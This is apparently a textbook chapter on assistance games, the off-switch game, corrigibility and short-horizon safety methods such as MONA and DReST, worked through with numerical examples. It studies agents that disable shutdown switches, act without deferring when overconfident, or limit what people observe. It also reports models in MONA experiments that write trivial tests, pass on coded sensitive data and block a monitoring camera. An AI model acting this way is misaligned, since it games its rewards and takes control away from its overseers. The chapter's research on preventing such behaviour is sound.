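Most of the planners described so far take the reward function R as given. For an agent that works for people, R is often the hardest part of the model for the designer to write down. If R leaves something out, a better planner pursues the wrong goal more effectively. One remedy is to treat the person's goal as part of the hidden state. The agent must then learn what the person wants, much as the agent in the tiger problem must learn where the tiger is.

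### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this idea as what later papers call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both see the state of the world and each other's actions.

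The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person and infers a reward function that explains their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with using that method directly. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The method also assumes that the person behaves as if no robot were learning from them, but efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach.

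In their example, the person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot can conclude that the person values the two about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 on their own two items to gain about 3.2 overall, so the best pair of policies includes teaching even though the reward function has no term for it.

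### Turning the game into a POMDP

The robot can't treat the person as a fixed part of the environment, because the person's actions depend on what the robot believes and will do next. In general, two agents with different information face a decentralised POMDP. Finding the best joint plan for such a problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single-agent POMDP can represent any such game. The agent is an imaginary coordinator that sees everything except θ. At each step, it chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. The person takes the action assigned to the true goal. The coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule.

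The hidden state consists of the world state and the goal, so the mail-and-coffee robot with four possible goals has 400 × 4 = 1,600 hidden states. Its belief covers only the four goals, because everyone can see the world state. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts only on the world state and its belief about the goal.

The reduction's drawback is its large number of actions. If the person has 5 actions and 4 possible goals, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible rules for choosing an action based on the goal. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator has 625 × 5 = 3,125 actions to compare at every step.

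Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. The person's action plays the part of the robot's observation, so the robot's plan is a policy tree that branches on what the person does. The planner already knows what each subtree is worth under each goal. The person knows the goal and will choose the action that leads to the best continuation, and the planner can work out which one that is:

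α(s) = R(s) + γ max over aᴴ of Σₛ′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) αᵥ₍ₐᴴ₎(s′)

Here, s includes the goal, aᴿ is the robot's action, aᴴ is the person's action, and v(aᴴ) is the subtree that follows aᴴ. This recursion takes the maximum over the person's actions instead of averaging over observations, as the ordinary recursion for a policy tree does, because the observation is now an action chosen by someone who shares the robot's goal. The planner compares 5 actions instead of 3,125 and still finds an optimal policy.

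Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task in which a person wants one of several recipes and the robot doesn't know which. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one ingredient or nothing. The table lists times for exact value iteration with two ingredients, so the person and the robot each have three actions.

| Recipes | Actions in the reduced POMDP | Ordinary update | New update |
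|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The saving applies only to the actions, so the number of plans still grows quickly. If the person and the robot have five actions each and there are ten useful plans for the remaining steps, the robot has 5 × 10⁵ = 500,000 candidate plans for the next sweep. The ordinary update would produce 312 million, but 500,000 is still a lot for a problem with four goals. For larger tasks, Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to PBVI and POMCP. In the 3,125-action case, with four ingredients and four recipes, the modified POMCP earned 0.63 on average in 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the original.

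The new update also drops the assumption that the person always acts optimally. The planner can replace the maximum with an average over the person's possible actions, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one, as long as those probabilities depend on how good each action is for the person.

In the solutions, the person often does something that would be pointless if they were working alone. In one case the robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because preparing a shared ingredient would leave the robot unsure which recipe they want. When the simulated person taught this way, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if the person sometimes erred. When the person acted as if alone, the rate fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if the person also erred. Malik and colleagues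 found some sign of such teaching in a small pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary.

### Settling the goal in one round

The robot needs almost no planning for some tasks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner adds one more, the person first. The intended shape needs either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

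A "literal" robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.2 in the first shape. A person who wants that shape has to place a block at the side, while a person who wants the other shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the first shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. The other shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top, which is wrong if the person wanted the first shape. Starting on top would also spoil the first shape, so the person cannot get it built. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below 1/3, however rational it takes the person to be.

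A "pragmatic" robot considers how a person would act if they knew they were dealing with a literal robot. Such a person would start on top if they wanted the mixed shape, because the literal robot is sure to understand that. A block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and the pragmatic robot becomes certain of it whatever its starting belief.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a single round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if each goal has its own signal and giving that signal does not reduce the reward the pair can earn. The algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, or 100 combinations in the example with 3,125 coordinator actions. Like QMDP, it assumes that the goal will be known after the current step, which is true in these games.

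The pragmatic robot does worse if the person isn't teaching. If the same belief of 0.2 matches how often people want each shape, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot never does if people use the signals. But if they act as if alone, half of those who want the mixed shape start at the side, and it fails in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot still gives the person more control, because its response depends on what the person does. A person who learns the convention can always get the shape they want from the pragmatic robot, but not from the literal one.

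### Learning to work together

In those results, both partners know the rules of the game and have worked out compatible policies in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In each of T rounds, the person sees a goal, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only that action, responds, and learns what reward they earned. Even with 4 goals and 5 actions each, there are 5⁴ × 5⁵, or about two million, pairs of fixed policies, so neither partner can try them all.

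Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Reducing the average shortfall per round tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the partners already share a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% unless NP = RP.

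The person also has to follow an algorithm, which changes policy rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. Real people are unlikely to follow it, so these results apply more to two programs, or to an assistant with a very patient user.

### Letting a person decide

An agent that is unsure of the person's goal has a reason to let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a single decision. The agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

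Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the agent can't tell which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly would approve the good acts and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

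| Person's error rate e | Wait for the person | Act at once | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Waiting is best only while e is below 0.4. Asking the person, like listening in the tiger problem, is worth doing only if the answer might change what happens.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the act might be good and might be bad. The same argument shows that information never lowers expected value. It depends on the agent treating the person's decision as evidence about the act. If the agent treats the off switch as a random event, waiting is a mixture of acting and switching off, and can't beat the better of the two. The row for e = 0.5 shows this case.

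The threshold of 0.4 is the agent's own chance of being wrong. In general, if the act is good with probability p ≥ 0.5, waiting is best only while e is below 1 − p. An agent that is 99% sure defers only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. This is sensible if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent with a wrong model follows the same rule. If it believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and the person errs 10% of the time, it acts at once, expecting a payoff of 9. It gets 2 on average, while waiting would have given 5. The incentive to defer is therefore weakest when the agent is overconfident, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

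Real people don't make errors on good and bad acts at the same rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses a separate error rate for each. (The formula in its main theorem has a mistake in the second term, but the proof has the correct version.) A person who approves everything makes no errors on good acts and always errs on bad ones, so waiting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. If the person stops every good act and approves every bad one, waiting is worth −4. Delay also lowers the value of waiting. If asking has a penalty of 3 and e is 0.1, waiting is worth 5 − 3 = 2, which again equals the value of acting at once, so the agent has no reason to ask.

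### When the person sees less than the agent

In the basic off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the person and the agent each see only part of the state. They find that the agent can have good reason to act without asking even when the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

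| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. A person on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it and declines. A person on 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the agent to run the old code without asking and wait only when it has the new code. The person can then infer from a request for approval that the code is new, and so agrees on 2.0 and declines on 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

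If the person knows everything the agent knows, an agent that always waits is optimal. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait. Between these cases, giving the person more information can make the optimal agent wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal agent always waits if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full version number, the best plan has the agent run one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Giving the agent a limited way to send messages can also make it wait less. If the agent can report everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again.

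Optimal plans of this kind require a person who knows the agent's policy and correctly infers what its waiting implies. If the person ignores what the waiting implies, giving them more information can lower the average payoff. In related work, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant that shares the person's goals can still have reason to limit what the person observes.

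### Building in deference

In these games, the agent defers only when its beliefs make deferring worthwhile. A designer may want it to defer regardless. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, and Soares and colleagues set out five requirements in 2015. The agent should:

- shut down when people ask it to
- not stop people from asking
- not bring about its own shutdown
- make sure that any agents it builds also accept shutdown
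- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five conditions for corrigibility in every POMDP of a certain class. In this class, the agent can replace its reward with a large constant, and the designer's reward mistakenly scores some catastrophic states as good. Nayebi instead adds up five separate scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights decrease in that order, steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the safety scores.

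For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and every irreversible effect gets the full penalty. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. In a single round the agent always waits, whatever it knows and however often the person errs. In the example with the ±10 act and a person who errs half the time, it waits and earns 1, while an ordinary agent would act and earn 2. Violations remain unlikely when planning and the learned scores are slightly wrong. With these weights, the chance of a violation is at most 2.3% if the error from imperfect planning plus four times the error in the learned scores comes to 0.01.

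Nayebi extends the result to T rounds, in which the agent can also start other agents. The proof assumes that every agent it starts inherits the same five scores and weights. It also assumes that the safety margins created by the gaps between the weights exceed

2 × (sum of the weights) × γ/(1 − γ)

which is the most that the agent's current choice could change its later total. (The task weight counts B times in the sum, where B is the largest possible task score.) The condition ensures that no future gain can justify a violation now, but it is very hard to meet. If the smallest margin is m, the definitions force the first weight above 2m and the next three above m, so the sum of the weights is above 5m. The condition then requires 10γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/11. The theorem covers many steps, but only for an agent that hardly cares about them.

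The bound on violations also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows, because a violation late in the run changes the discounted total very little. At γ = 0.05, going from one round to five multiplies the bound by more than 168,000. Another part of the theorem guarantees that the person benefits overall, but over several rounds its condition can hold only if every safe step earns the maximum task score and there is no error. In the single-round version, the person benefits if they reliably stop acts that look harmful.

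A 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, because someone still has to build reliable measures of the five scores. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the requirements. He argues that a randomised program can settle the question in polynomial time if the number of steps is fixed. This claim seems too strong for very rare failures. An agent could pick random values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if those values made the formula true. Deciding whether its chance of misbehaving is exactly zero would then mean deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. Sampling can still rule out common failures. If 1,000 runs show none, the failure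 rate is probably below 0.3%.

### The horizon as a safety measure

Nayebi's condition on γ protects people by making the future nearly worthless to the agent. A designer can also use a short horizon for this purpose. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it runs, and its operator will switch it off after the current step. It could instead spend the current step disabling the switch, with a penalty of 5. With k steps left, including the current one, complying earns 1 and disabling earns (k − 1) − 5, so an undiscounted agent disables the switch only if k is above 7. With γ = 0.85 it never does, because later rewards total at most 0.85/0.15 = 5.67, less than the 6 needed to make up for the penalty and the lost reward of 1.

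A fixed lifetime of 100 steps gives no protection here, because the agent has 100 steps left when it starts. The horizon has to be short at every step. The designer can keep it short with a sliding window or a heavy discount, but only the discount preserves time consistency.

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning (2021) puts the limit into the model that the agent plans with. The agent learns as accurate a model of the real world as it can, but chooses its actions by solving a different model, which the designer has edited. In one version, the world in the edited model ends after a few steps. Even if the agent has strong evidence that the real world continues, it doesn't use that evidence to choose its actions.

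#### Short horizons with human approval

A short horizon can also be used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a later reward in ways that nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Overseers base this approval on how useful they expect the proposed step to be later. Any foresight in the agent's behaviour then has to come from a plan that the overseer finds sensible.

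Suppose a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns 1 if the program passes. It passes strict tests half the time and trivial tests every time. The overseer scores strict tests at 0.7 and trivial ones at 0.4. Ordinary training with approval added gives an expected total of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 for strict tests and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA the first step earns only its approval score, so the model learns to write strict tests. Adding approval works in this example only because MONA also stops the later reward from flowing back to the first step.

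Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings. In test-driven programming of this kind, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second setting, a model reviewed loan applications in two stages, and ordinary training taught it to pass on a sensitive detail about the applicant in coded form. In the third, a set of gridworlds, an agent earned reward by pushing boxes into a hole and could block the camera that was meant to stop it from pushing in too many. MONA prevented these strategies, even though the overseer couldn't necessarily recognise them. It does not prevent a trick that earns reward within a single step, and it can't teach a good long plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of the early steps.

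#### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's proposal leaves the horizon unchanged but gives the agent "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). The agent prefers some runs to others of the same length but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose it could pay one coin to make a later shutdown more likely. However long the run turned out to be, the agent would end up with one coin fewer than it could have had in a run of that length. In return it would get only a change in the odds of the two lengths, which it doesn't care about, so it has no reason to pay. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay to be shut down early.

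Thornley and colleagues train for this with a reward scheme called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"). The agent plays a series of short rounds without remembering the earlier ones. In each round, its reward is the share it collects of the coins available in a run of the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that falls each time it has already chosen that length:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/K)

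Here i is the number of the round, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, K is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the factor in the second round is 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that collects every coin earns 1.949 over two rounds if it always picks the long run, and 2.001 on average if it picks each length with equal probability. In small gridworlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown, agents trained with ordinary rewards nearly always chose the same length. Agents trained with DReST varied the length and still collected coins effectively. It is much harder to tell whether a large model would keep this indifference in situations unlike its training.

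#### Objections

A time-limited agent might build a successor with no time limit. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid what the successor does after the agent's own horizon, so it will build one if that is the quickest way to finish its current task. A short horizon therefore needs a separate rule about successors, such as Nayebi's requirement that new agents inherit their maker's values. An overseer who has to approve each step can also refuse to let the agent start new agents.

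The agent might also be unsure how many steps remain. Suppose the agent that could disable its switch has been told that it has five steps left. Disabling is then worth 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 1 for complying. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it will really run for 1,000 steps, disabling is worth 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 999 − 5 = 8.95, so a small doubt reverses the decision. With a discount factor of 0.85, even an endless run adds at most 5.67 to the total, and a 1% chance of one adds less than 0.06. This is a good reason to combine a finite horizon with a discount. Holtman's planning world avoids the problem because the end of the run is part of the model, not something the agent estimates. An agent that satisfies POST also avoids it, because it has no preference about how long the run lasts.

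Short horizons also rule out useful plans, including asking a person. Suppose the agent proposing the ±10 act has to wait one step for an answer, asking has a penalty of 1, and the person errs 10% of the time. Over a two-step horizon, asking is worth −1 + 5 = 4, compared with 2 for acting at once. An agent that counts only the current step compares −1 with 2 and acts without asking. A designer who shortens the horizon to make an agent safer can therefore remove its reason to consult anyone, unless approval is part of the immediate reward, as it is in MONA.

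An agent near the end of its horizon may also take more risk, because it doesn't count harm that arrives later. An agent with limited resources can have a similar incentive. Suppose it has 1 unit left and stops as soon as it runs out. A safe option gains 1. A gamble gains 4 or loses 6 with equal probability, so the person the agent works for loses 1 on average. The agent can lose only its 1 remaining unit, so it values the gamble at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and takes it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analysed agents of this kind in 2025 and found that the threat of being cut off can lead a rational agent to take too much risk or too little. The designer can remove the incentive to gamble in this example by counting the whole loss of 6 in the agent's reward. Harm that arrives after the horizon is harder to include, because someone has to predict it at the step that causes it.
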